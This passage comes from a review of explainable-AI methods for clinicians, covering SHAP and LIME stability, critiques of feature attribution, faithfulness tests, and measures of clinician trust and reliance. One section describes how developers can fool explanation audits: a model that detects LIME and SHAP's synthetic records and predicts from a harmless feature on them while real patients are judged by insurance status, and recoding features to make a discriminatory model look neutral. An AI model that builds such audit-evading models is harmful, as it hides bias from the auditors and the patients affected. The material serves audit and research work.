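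Patel trained a random forest on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and then froze it. A small program replaced each age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the forest. Patel tested 3, 5 and 10 bands, either of equal width or holding equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was entered as 29. Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people under each scheme and with the original ages.

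Rerunning the programs on the same data changed the results little. Age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.09 percentage points for KernelSHAP and 0.44 for LIME. But the forest had only 12 features, and KernelSHAP tested 1,500 of the 4,096 possible groups of features. With 40 features, it could test only a minute fraction of the groups, and reruns might differ more.

Banding had a larger effect on SHAP. Patel called a change large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between reruns. Depending on the scheme, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP value for age while the forest's yes-or-no prediction stayed the same. That prediction changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. The forest's overall accuracy and feature rankings barely changed. The median correlation between the old and new rankings never fell below 0.979, and the top three features were typically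 the same.

"Large" here means large compared with very small random variation. Under the scheme that produced the 94%, the typical change was about 2 percentage points of predicted probability, enough to alter a printed bar. Under the scheme that produced the 45%, it was about 0.1 points, which would disappear when a display rounds to whole numbers. A doctor who looks only at the top three factors would usually notice no change under either scheme.

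The main limitation Patel states is that banding changes the input as well as the explanation, because the forest now receives the same age for a 17-year-old and a 40-year-old. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, explaining the forest with the banding step in front of it is identical to explaining the unchanged forest when the ages of the person and the comparison group are all banded. Some of the movement may therefore reflect a real change in how the forest processed that person's data, and this design cannot separate that part from the rest. The study also covers only one feature, one type of model and one non-medical dataset.

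LIME's weight for age changed by more than its variation between reruns in only two of the six schemes. LIME's greater randomness may have hidden an effect similar to SHAP's, so this result doesn't make it the safer choice. SHAP values must also add up to the prediction, so any change in the output has to appear in some bar, whereas with LIME it can go into the starting value. Patel cites work by Krishna and colleagues, who found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that practitioners resolve these disagreements with improvised rules. A clinician who sees only one chart can't tell that another method would have produced a different one.

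### Theoretical objections and the replies

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP by proving that only one way of dividing credit among features satisfies three conditions: the bars add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's bar never shrinks when the model changes to make that feature count for more. Kumar and colleagues reply that uniqueness is only as persuasive as the conditions behind it. The standard version of the proof treats features as players in a game, and one condition requires that when two games are added together, each player's credits also add. Kumar and colleagues report that game theorists consider this condition mathematically convenient but harder to justify than the others, and they see little reason to accept it for models with interactions, though it suits models that are sums.

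They also show how a bar can mislead someone who wants to change the outcome. Suppose a score is $2-(x-1)^2$, where the only feature, $x$, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score is 0, and a person with $x=1$ scores 2, the maximum, so the SHAP value of $x$ is +2. The positive bar suggests that raising $x$ would raise the score further, but any change in $x$ would lower it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this worry into a theorem. They ask whether a user can tell from a feature's bar how the prediction would respond to a change in that feature, for instance whether a higher value would raise or lower it. Their result covers any method with two properties. The bars must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, and when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each bar must depend only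 on its own function. SHAP has both properties. For a rich enough family of models, including neural networks of reasonable size, every way of using the bars to choose between two possible answers satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of choosing correctly when one answer is true, and specificity is the guaranteed chance when the other is true. A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and no way of reading the bars can guarantee a better combination.

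The proof relies on the fact that each bar is measured against the average. Suppose two models use only saturation, so that its bar is the patient's risk minus the average risk. Both models predict 46% for any saturation close to her 92%. Their predictions differ at more distant values, so the average risk is 20% in one and 46% in the other. Her bar is therefore +26 percentage points in the first model and 0 in the second, yet a small change in her saturation would not change either prediction. The same method can produce two models that give her the same bar but whose predictions move in opposite directions when her saturation changes slightly.

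People do draw such conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival result. Under the theorem, this inference is not guaranteed in general to beat a guess, although the theorem is a worst-case result and does not apply to linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that a doctor who wonders how a saturation of 95% would change the prediction can simply enter 95% and run the model again.

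Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* how far an explanation narrows down the models that could have produced it. They prove that neither SHAP nor anchors are informative in this sense if the model could be any decision tree, and derive conditions under which explanations are informative. A chart can therefore add more when the user already knows more about the type of model.

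Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of conditions that guarantees the output, an idea the previous section applied to paths through trees. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that exact SHAP values can give zero to a relevant feature and a larger value to an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

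A constructed model shows how this happens. Everyone who arrives by ambulance gets a risk of 40%. Everyone else gets 50% with a high CRP and 10% with a normal one. If the four combinations are equally common, the average risk is 35%. For an ambulance patient with a high CRP, the 40% depends only on arrival by ambulance. If the software adds CRP first, the risk rises from 35% to 45%, and adding the ambulance then lowers it to 40%. If it adds the ambulance first, the risk rises from 35% to 40%, and CRP changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, CRP contributes +5 percentage points and the ambulance contributes 0.

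One answer is that SHAP was never meant to give a guarantee. The +5 correctly reflects that a high CRP raises the average risk before anyone knows how the patient arrived. Critics dispute whether that is a sensible meaning of "importance" for this patient, and most doctors would probably side with them, since no change in her CRP could alter the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models that predict a number. Not all the critics have abandoned Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps it but proposes a logic-based way to compute the scores that avoids the reported failures.

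Defenders of explanation methods mostly accept the counterexamples but question how much they matter. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* compares the methods to a toaster, which is worth owning even though it can give someone a shock. It notes that SHAP values reproduce the coefficients of a linear model and the curves of an additive one, and reports from experience that different methods usually give a coherent picture. Cinà and colleagues compare the methods to p-values, which many researchers misuse without anyone concluding that science should drop significance tests. They point to work on measuring the uncertainty of explanations and recommend better training for users.

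These replies are strongest for models without interactions, but a hospital using such a model could print its terms or curves directly and would have little need for SHAP. A hospital does need SHAP for models with interactions, and Mindful Modeler concedes that interpretation is trickier for those. It also concedes that it is practically impossible to establish whether explanation methods do more good than harm overall.

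### Attributions built to mislead

A developer can also make the bars wrong on purpose, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 in work that Kumar and colleagues describe. The trick relies on the artificial patient records that LIME and KernelSHAP create. A hospital that wanted to hide its model's use of insurance status could build a program that first checks whether a record looks like a real patient's. The program predicts from insurance status if the record looks real, and from CRP if an odd combination of values makes it look artificial. Because the explanation method mostly sends in artificial records, it shows CRP driving the predictions, even though the predictions for real patients depend on insurance status.

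Cinà and colleagues cite advice to keep unrealistic records out of approximate SHAP calculations. Researchers have developed methods for generating more realistic records, but these methods require a second model of how the features are related, which can introduce its own errors. An auditor can avoid the problem by comparing the program's predictions for similar real patients with different insurance.

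Researchers later found a way to mislead without building a special model. Patel reports that Hwang and colleagues showed in 2025 that changing only how the data represent a feature, such as by grouping ages into bands, can shift SHAP values while the trained model stays the same. They noted that someone could use this to make a discriminatory model look neutral. Patel's results suggest that the size of a bar is easier to shift than its rank, at least for that one feature. A developer who wants to hide a feature that ranks first might therefore need a more drastic change than banding.

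### Prediction and cause

Even a faithful chart shows what moved the prediction, which may have nothing to do with what causes the disease. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a model by Zech and colleagues for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, which relied on marks specific to the hospital that took them. If one hospital treats more pneumonia than another, its marks do help predict the disease. A faithful display would then show the mark as raising the patient's risk, even though the mark doesn't cause pneumonia and erasing it wouldn't help the patient.

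The mistake is much easier to make when the factor sounds medical. A model might assign a higher risk to patients who take a particular drug because doctors prescribe it to the sickest people. The chart would then show the drug as a risk factor, and a doctor might be tempted to stop prescribing it. Cinà and colleagues state the general rule that an explanation has a causal interpretation only if the model does.

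### Testing whether the bars are faithful

Researchers usually test faithfulness by deletion. They remove the features that the chart ranks highest, run the model again, and check whether the prediction changes more than it does when they remove features at random. In the first two-feature model, removing saturation lowers the prediction by 40 points and removing CRP lowers it by 30, so a SHAP chart that ranks saturation first would pass.

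Researchers dispute such tests partly because the model still needs some value in place of the missing one. Kumar and colleagues cite Hooker and Mentch, who found that substituting values can force a model to make predictions for patients unlike any in its training data. A large drop may then reflect how unusual the artificial patient is more than how important the feature is. Retraining the model without the feature avoids this problem, but the researcher is then testing a different model from the one the hospital uses.

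Deletion tests also favour explanations that use the same operation. Occlusion scores each feature by removing it, so it will do perfectly on a test that removes one feature at a time. Both fail in the same cases. When a patient has two findings and either is enough to raise the risk, removing one changes nothing, so the test would make a chart that credits both seem wrong.

Other checks are easier to pass and show less. SHAP bars add up to the right total by construction, so checking the total is pointless. LIME can report how much of the variation in the model's nearby outputs its weighted sum reproduces. In Patel's study, the typical figure was only about 55%. Grouping ages into bands barely changed this figure, even under the scheme that changed LIME's weights the most, so it would not have alerted anyone to the change in weights.

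A better test starts with a specific question about the model's behavior and gets the true answer from the model. Bilodeau and colleagues did this with neural networks trained on eight standard datasets of tables and images. For one example at a time, they varied a single feature slightly, kept the others fixed, and recorded whether raising or lowering the feature gave a higher average output. They then checked whether the feature's attribution predicted the answer. SHAP did little better than guessing. LIME and two methods that use the model's slope at the example's own values did better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

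These results concern small changes to one feature, and SHAP might still give a useful account of why a patient differs from the average. A hospital would have to decide which question its doctors will use the bars to answer, then test the display on that question with its own model.

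## How trust, confidence and reliance are measured

Tests on the model can show how faithfully a display represents it, but not how the display affects clinicians. Questionnaires measure what *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) calls perceived trust, while clinicians' behaviour shows demonstrated trust. Researchers have studied perceived trust more.

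### Trust ratings

The simplest instrument is a single question, such as "How much do you trust this tool?", answered on a scale from 1 to 7. It takes seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every patient. A single overall rating records how much trust a clinician reports, but not which patients she would trust the tool with. For example, in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 75% expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients but only 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care.

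*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) proposes a longer questionnaire, the Trust Scale Recommended for XAI (explainable AI). Users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with eight statements: they are confident in the tool, its outputs are predictable, they can count on it to be correct all the time, they feel safe relying on it, it works quickly, they are wary of it, it does better than a novice, and they like using it for decisions. Agreeing with the wariness statement indicates less trust, so researchers must reverse its score before adding up the answers.

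The total can be higher because the tool is fast or because clinicians like it, and neither has much to do with whether its advice is right. No clinical model is correct all the time, so a clinician who strongly agrees with that item trusts the tool too much.

None of the scale's eight statements mentions an explanation, so researchers have to compare scores with and without the display to learn its effect. The scale is also meant for people with considerable experience of the tool. Its developers advise against using it straight after an explanation, before the person has used the tool, although that is the most natural time to give it in a short experiment. They infer its reliability from its overlap with older scales.

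One of those older scales, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, is the most commonly used trust questionnaire in AI research. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them. Two separate factors, trust and distrust, described the answers better than a single scale running from distrust to trust. A display that gives a sensible reason for one patient and an odd reason for the next could therefore make a doctor both more trusting and more distrustful, and a single total score might not change.

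TrAAIT (Theory of Trust and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Technology) is a questionnaire for clinicians. According to *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025), it covers the credibility of the information, the performance of the system and the value of the application. A higher score means clinicians think better of the tool in one or more of these respects, whether or not their opinion is justified. If the score rises only because of application value, clinicians may find the tool more useful without believing its predictions any more than before.

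Mertz and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of trust in healthcare AI. Only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition, so two papers that report higher trust may have measured different things.

### Confidence ratings

A higher confidence rating shows only that clinicians feel surer of their own decisions. Suppose a doctor is right about 65 of 100 patients with or without a display, and the display raises her average confidence from 65% to 80%. Her confidence now exceeds her accuracy by 15 percentage points. Researchers who reported only confidence could present this as a benefit.

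Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found four studies in which case difficulty also affected confidence, so confidence could be higher in the display condition just because its cases were easier.

A doctor may even become surer of her own plan because she disagrees with the advice, reads the tool's reasons and finds them weak.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the tool's advice. It can be high even if the tool had almost no influence. Suppose doctors would have made the same choice as the tool for 80 of 100 patients without seeing its advice, and do so for 84 after seeing it. The agreement rate is 84%, but the advice changed only four decisions.

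The switching rate deals with this because doctors record a decision before the advice appears. Here the doctors initially disagreed with the tool about 20 patients and switched to its advice on four, a rate of 20%. A higher switching rate is better evidence of influence. However, on a real shift, doctors may not commit to a decision before they see the advice.

When the decision is a quantity, researchers can measure how far it moved:

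$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{initial}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial}}$$

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation, the tool advises 6, and she then orders 5. Her weight of advice is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. She would score 0 if she had stayed at 2 and 1 if she had ordered 6. A negative value would mean she moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 would mean she went past it.

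If the patient needs 6 units, the surgeon was 4 short and is now only 1 short, so the 0.75 did some good. If the patient needs 2, her first order was exactly right and she has now ordered 3 too many. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. (Wrong advice can also help. If the patient needs 4 units, the tool is 2 too high, but the surgeon has gone from 2 short to 1 over.)

Averages lose more information. If five surgeons ignore the advice and five adopt it completely, the mean is 0.5, the same as if all ten had moved halfway toward it. And if a surgeon's first order is already 6, matching the tool's recommendation, the formula divides by zero and the researcher has to exclude the case, even though the tool's agreement may have made her much more confident.

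Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. Of the 18 that measured what clinicians did, eight used agreement, five used switching on a yes/no decision and two used weight of advice.

### Appropriate reliance

To tell good reliance from bad, a researcher needs to know which advice was right. Suppose doctors decide whether to admit each of 100 patients, and the tool's advice is right for 70 of them. One group sees the prediction alone and another sees it with a display. In this invented example, the display raises the average trust rating from 4.5 to 5.5 out of 7, and the decisions change as follows:

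| | Advice right (70 patients) | Advice wrong (30 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Appropriate reliance: 56 without the display, 63 with it | Over-reliance: 9 without, 24 with |
| Not followed | Under-reliance: 14 without, 7 with | Appropriate rejection: 21 without, 6 with |

With the display, the doctors agree with the tool on 87 patients, up from 65, but their correct decisions (top left and bottom right) fall from 77 to 69. Following the tool every time would give 70 correct decisions, so the doctors do better than that without the display and slightly worse with it.

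The loss comes from how the display changed the two columns. If $p$ is the share of advice that is right, and the display raises the rate of following right advice by $\Delta_R$ and wrong advice by $\Delta_W$, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=p\,\Delta_R-(1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

Here the change in accuracy is 0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.50 = −0.08, or eight fewer correct decisions per 100 patients. If the tool had been right more than about 83% of the time, the same two changes in behaviour would have improved accuracy. A result from one tool therefore may not carry over to a less accurate one, even if clinicians react to the display in the same way.

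The formula works because admission is a yes/no decision, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice has chosen correctly. In diagnosis, a doctor can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong one, so the researcher also has to score the final decision.

### Designs that inflate trust

Several common faults in experiments make displays look better than they are. One is showing every clinician the prediction alone first and the prediction with its explanation last. By the time they see the explanation, clinicians have practised with the task and the tool, and may have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Researchers have to vary the order of the two conditions or give them to different clinicians, because randomising the order of the patients doesn't fix the problem.

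Another fault is the lack of a group that sees the prediction without the display. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time unaided and 78% of the time with a tool that includes a display. The prediction alone might have brought them to 78% too, or to 80%. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 86 of which compared clinicians working with AI to clinicians working without it. That comparison measures the value of the whole tool and cannot isolate the effect of the display.

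Leaving out wrong advice makes a study even more misleading. If the researchers in the invented example had used only the 70 patients for whom the tool was right, they would have seen accuracy rise from 80% to 90% along with trust, and the display would have looked like a clear success. Only 13 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review separated right advice from wrong.

Twelve of those 45 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Researchers can easily plant errors this way, but clinicians are then reacting to advice that no real model gave. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 papers for using simulated AI because they wanted explanations subject to the limits of real methods. Their review may therefore leave out some of the experiments best suited to detecting over-reliance.

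The wording of a questionnaire can also suggest the answer. In the survey of acute-care clinicians, 79% agreed that understanding AI outputs increases trust. This figure reflects what clinicians believe about transparency, because the researchers did not vary how much they understood and then measure their trust. *Metrics for Explainable AI* includes a separate scale for satisfaction with explanations, with an item on whether the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the tool. A clinician can agree that it does and still follow wrong advice as often as before. Most of the studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed used their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study.

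Many samples are very small. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 evaluations of decision support with explanations. The median sample was about 16 participants, and only nine studies had at least 30. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 21 of 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants.

Small samples exaggerate effects when researchers mainly publish significant results. Suppose a display truly raises trust by 0.3 points, and individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 1.2. With 16 clinicians, the average change has to exceed about 0.64 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Any significant rise will therefore be more than twice the true one. A study that small could also easily miss a real fall in accuracy.

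### What the reviews count

Whether explanations seem to work depends heavily on which outcome a reviewer counts. Gambetti and colleagues classified each study by clinicians' overall perception of the explained tool, while Jackson and colleagues counted effects on trust-related attitudes separately from effects on performance.

| Review and outcome | Better or higher | Neutral or no effect | Worse or lower |
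|---|---|---|---|
| Gambetti and colleagues: perception of the tool | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Jackson and colleagues: trust-related attitudes | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Jackson and colleagues: performance | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The first row, in which explanations appear at worst harmless, obscures some unfavourable findings. It lists a dermatology study as positive, although explanations raised trust and confidence without significantly improving diagnosis, and a neurology study as neutral, although clinicians who found the tool more explainable tended to perform worse.

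The reviews also differ in study size. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 decision-makers, which would exclude most of the studies in Gambetti and colleagues' survey. Jackson and colleagues' more mixed results may partly reflect these larger samples, but the outcomes differ too, so we can't separate the two explanations using the table.

Lower trust is sometimes the better result. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, trust fell when the explanation accompanied incorrect advice, which is what a useful display should achieve. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. Jackson and colleagues write in their abstract that explainable AI increased clinicians' trust, which somewhat overstates a result found in four of ten studies. They add that this could include trust in incorrect recommendations.

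Strong and colleagues cover AI tools in general, with or without explanations. Of their 140 studies, 57 measured trust, and 28 of those reported higher trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the tool. Eleven reported changed behaviour, such as fewer overrides or more advice-taking. Researchers had far fewer chances to find a change in behaviour, because only 17 of the 57 studies observed it, while 41 used self-reports. The counts therefore don't show that trust rises more often than behaviour changes. Strong and colleagues say that existing studies cannot establish how far stated trust and actual reliance diverge, and they warn against treating higher reported trust as evidence of well-calibrated reliance.

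Eleven of the 57 studies also reported trust that matched the tool's competence, while ten reported problems such as over-reliance, unwarranted distrust or a collapse of trust after an error. A study could count in several groups. Only six used a measure designed to test calibration, so at least five of the eleven favourable findings must be based on other evidence. Strong and colleagues count higher diagnostic accuracy among the signs of calibrated trust, but accuracy can rise simply because clinicians follow a good tool more often, whether its advice is right or wrong.

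The counts also depend on definitions. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that about 30 of 82 studies measured trust, 22 measured confidence and only two measured reliance, which they define as willingness to hand control to the machine. They classify changed decisions separately, under "explanation power", meaning how well the reasons persuade the user to accept the prediction. Ten studies measured explanation power through changed decisions, changed perceptions or agreement with the system. Only five of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together.

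## What happened when clinicians were shown decision paths

Few researchers have shown clinicians a decision path and measured how they responded. The most direct test of trust compared a decision tree with other ways of presenting reasons, but not with a prediction shown without reasons. Smaller studies examined how well people understand such displays and whether clinicians accept wrong predictions.

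### Trust ratings for four formats

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung lesions with a simulated conversational AI. The possible diagnoses, such as early cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation, can look alike on a scan. Doctors had up to 90 seconds to read each patient's records. They then saw the AI's diagnosis and an explanation of it, and chose one of three diagnoses.

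The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or a text with the key evidence highlighted. The researchers paired each format with a high-reliability AI and a low-reliability AI, which suggested wrong diagnoses more often. Every doctor worked through five patients in each of the eight combinations, 40 in total, and the order of the combinations varied between doctors. After each set of five, the doctors completed a standard questionnaire on mental load and TrAAIT, the clinicians' trust questionnaire described in the previous section.

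| Format | Trust (out of 5) | Mental load (lower is easier) | Seconds per patient | Correct diagnoses | Doctors who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 4.17 | 7.92 | 92 | 96.4% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 4.05 | 6.87 | 93 | 97.3% | 5 |
| Flowchart | 3.53 | 8.35 | 106 | 95.5% | 2 |
| Table | 3.02 | 7.34 | 88 | 96.8% | 3 |

(The other four doctors had no favourite.)

Doctors found highlighted text slightly more credible than the tree, although Chu and colleagues had predicted that the tree would rank highest and the text lowest. Doctors who preferred the text said that they knew the format from existing chatbots and that it kept the whole clinical context in view. The flowchart scored half a point below the tree even though it also shows reasoning as a series of steps, so presenting reasoning as a path isn't enough to make doctors trust a display.

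The AI's reliability affected trust more than the format did. Average trust was 4.66 with the reliable AI and 2.72 with the unreliable one, a gap of 1.94 points. The largest gap between formats was 1.15, and trust was 0.52 higher with the tree than with the flowchart. The effect of format on trust did not differ significantly between the reliable and unreliable AI. If the tree had helped doctors judge the AI, it should have raised trust in the reliable version and lowered it in the unreliable one, but a study of 22 people could easily miss that pattern.

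Some of the published statistics are hard to reconcile. Chu and colleagues report that the 0.12-point gap between text and tree is significant (p = 0.023). But with their standard deviations of 1.03 and 0.78, a paired test on 22 doctors could not give a p-value that low after the correction for multiple comparisons they describe, however consistent the doctors were. They also report an average of 4.66 with a standard deviation of 1.10 on a five-point scale. That requires nearly every score to be 5 and a few to be close to 1, yet they report no substantial departure from a normal distribution. It is safest to treat the text and the tree as tied.

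It is also unclear whether the trees showed anything a model had computed. The researchers embedded the four explanation formats in a prototype based on Docus.ai, a commercial diagnostic product, and set the frequency of errors themselves. They do not describe a model that ran the displayed tests or a surrogate fitted to one, and they report no fidelity score. They say the formats reorganised information without adding diagnostic evidence. The 4.05 is therefore a rating of the tree as a layout, and doctors might have rated a made-up tree the same. The study cannot show that the tree raised trust, because no doctor used the AI without an explanation.

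### Effort and understanding

The tree's clearest advantage was its low mental load. It was also the fastest format when the AI was reliable, at 79 seconds per patient, but took 107 seconds when the AI was unreliable. That 28-second increase was larger than the increases for the flowchart (14 seconds), the text (9) and the table (6).

Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time verifying the AI's recommendations. If so, the tree may have encouraged them to check the AI when it was unreliable. Doctors may also just have needed longer to make sense of a tree that led to a wrong diagnosis. Higher accuracy with the tree when the AI was unreliable would have supported the first explanation, but the researchers found no significant difference.

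Decision trees seem to demand more of clinicians than risk-factor charts do. For the COVID-19 study mentioned earlier, Bergomi and colleagues recruited ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine. After watching a training video, each clinician reviewed the cases of ten real patients from the same hospital, each with a prediction of hospital or home care. Every case came with three explanations in random order: an AraucanaXAI tree, a SHAP chart and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by probabilities.

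The clinicians rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that each explanation was intuitively understandable and that it helped them to take a proper decision. Bergomi and colleagues call these qualities understandability and actionability. SHAP scored highest on both, followed by the tree and then the Bayesian network. The researchers chart how often clinicians gave each rating but state no averages in the text. Orłowska's master's thesis on the same study, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, describes the tree's scores as slightly lower than SHAP's and its mental load as higher. Two clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and both spent an average of over 30 seconds on each tree and 17 seconds on each SHAP chart.

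The Bayesian network's low rating is some evidence against the advice to prefer readable models, because the network was the only one of the three explanations that displayed the predicting model itself. The other two were post hoc explanations of a boosted model. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that the training session may not have explained the network well enough.

Preferences varied between specialties. When asked which explanation suited each case best, the infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, while the emergency doctors chose SHAP 44% of the time and the tree 36%. One emergency doctor who thought aloud liked the trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Each specialty had five doctors, so one or two with strong preferences could account for much of this difference. The ratings of SHAP and the tree did not differ significantly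 by specialty.

Across the whole study, clinicians who found an explanation easier to understand also tended to find it more helpful. Among emergency doctors looking at trees, however, the correlation was only 0.17 and not significant, so a doctor may understand a tree and still not know what to do with the patient.

Physicians gave trees higher marks when the alternatives were more obscure. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, developed a program that learns trees from doctors' past decisions, such as when to order a brain scan for someone with suspected Alzheimer's disease. The trees change from visit to visit as the patient's history builds up. Five practising UK physicians, who did not know which method was the researchers' own, scored four kinds of model out of ten for how well they could understand the decision process:

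| Model | Understandability (out of 10) | Accuracy in predicting scans (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Single fixed tree | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| POETREE's changing trees | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| Regions on a map of possible disease states | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 |

The physicians understood the fixed tree best, although it predicted doctors' decisions barely better than chance. The neural network's score of 0.3 is unsurprising, since the researchers showed it as rows of eight unlabelled numbers for each visit. The physicians also said POETREE's flow chart was the display closest to their own approach to care. This is evidence that the flow chart is plausible, but the researchers measured neither trust nor reliance in the consultation.

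Even POETREE's readable tree simplifies the model behind it. At each split, the full model weighs all the features together, while the readable tree keeps only the one with the largest weight. This lowered the accuracy score slightly, from 0.62 to 0.59, but a physician looking at the tree cannot see that the full model used other features.

People without medical training can find even a tiny decision tree difficult. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 lay people about mock-up explanations for four tasks, including predicting the user's own diabetes risk. A tree with two features and two layers confused some participants, but all of them intuitively understood a bar chart of feature importance. Doctors are more used to flow charts, so they may react differently.

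Many participants looked mainly at the branch that matched their own details. One wanted the display to mark his position on the tree, and Jin and colleagues suggest either highlighting the user's branch or showing only that branch. The second option would remove the neighbouring branches, which other participants used to work out what would change the prediction.

### Accuracy and wrong predictions

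In Chu and colleagues' experiment, doctors were right so often that no format could have improved their accuracy by much. Based on their accuracy percentages, they made 6 mistakes with the tree, 7 with the table, 8 with the text and 10 with the flowchart, out of 220 diagnoses per format. The AI's reliability did have a significant effect. Doctors made about 11 mistakes in 440 diagnoses with the reliable AI and 20 in 440 with the unreliable one.

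The doctors could apparently solve most of the cases themselves. Chu and colleagues do not report how often the unreliable AI was wrong, but if it was wrong about one patient in five, it would have given 88 wrong diagnoses. The doctors made only about 20 mistakes in that condition, so they would have rejected at least 68 of the 88. They had read the records before seeing the AI's diagnosis and had only three options, so many may not have needed the explanation to spot an error. The researchers warn that the high accuracy and the three-way choice may have hidden differences between formats.

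The researchers had decided to count a hypothesis as supported only if every part of it was correct, and none of their five hypotheses met that standard, though several were partly correct. They correctly predicted that the flowchart would impose the highest mental load, but they expected the table to impose the lowest, and the tree did. They also expected the tree to give the highest accuracy and the shortest times, and to be the doctors' favourite. The tree did have the highest accuracy, but the difference was too small to count as evidence.

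The Pavia clinicians faced many more wrong predictions and accepted most of them. They agreed with 86% of predictions on average, with individual rates from 70% to 100%. Orłowska writes that only half of the predictions were correct. Bergomi and colleagues chose the cases to produce that split, giving each clinician five correct and five incorrect predictions, so the 50% does not measure the model's accuracy.

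The ten clinicians made 100 judgements and agreed with the tool in 86 of them. Even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they must also have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 incorrect ones, or 72%. They were therefore right in at most 64 of the 100 judgements.

Several features of the study make it hard to blame the displays for this:

- Bergomi and colleagues asked for agreement once per patient, after the clinician had seen all three explanations. The 86% therefore cannot show whether the tree led to more or less agreement than SHAP.
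- The clinicians did not record a decision before seeing the prediction, so they might have made the same choices unaided.
- All the correct predictions came first, which gave clinicians five good experiences with the tool before its first error. The researchers chose this order so that early errors would not prejudice clinicians against the explanations.
- A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. The think-aloud sessions suggested that many of these cases were borderline, so some of the clinicians who agreed with a "wrong" prediction may have had good reasons.

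Bergomi and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the tree may encourage critical reasoning and reduce over-reliance because it demands more effort. Their design could not test this, and the results from the two clinicians who thought aloud offer little support for it. Both spent the longest on the trees and agreed with 90% of the predictions. The researchers do not report how clinicians responded to the two trees that contradicted the model.

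Agreement tended to rise with years of experience. The three clinicians who said they were familiar with AI agreed less often than average, at 70% to 80%, while the two who were sceptical of AI agreed 90% of the time. In a group of ten, these patterns could easily be chance, but the sceptics' high agreement is a reminder that attitudes to AI need not predict behaviour. Orłowska takes the high overall agreement as a sign that clinicians generally trusted the explanations. Agreement is evidence of what they accepted, but the study did not include a trust scale.

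### The same prediction with and without an explanation

An older study of trauma care included the comparison that both of these lacked. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, worked with a Bayesian network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot properly, within ten minutes of an injured patient's arrival. They explained its predictions in written steps instead of a drawn tree:

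1. The text lists the findings that support the prediction and those that count against it. For one patient, blood in the chest and a low level of consciousness raised the risk, while a normal lactate level lowered it.
2. It names the unmeasured conditions through which those findings affect the prediction, such as how badly the tissues are injured and how much oxygen reaches them.
3. It shows how each finding affects each of those conditions.

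The text is similar to a decision-path display but isn't one, because it contains no yes/no tests. Its first step resembles a list of risk factors, but the text as a whole traces a route from findings to prediction, which the program derives from the network itself. Like occlusion, the program measures a finding's influence by removing it, and it can miss findings for the same reason.

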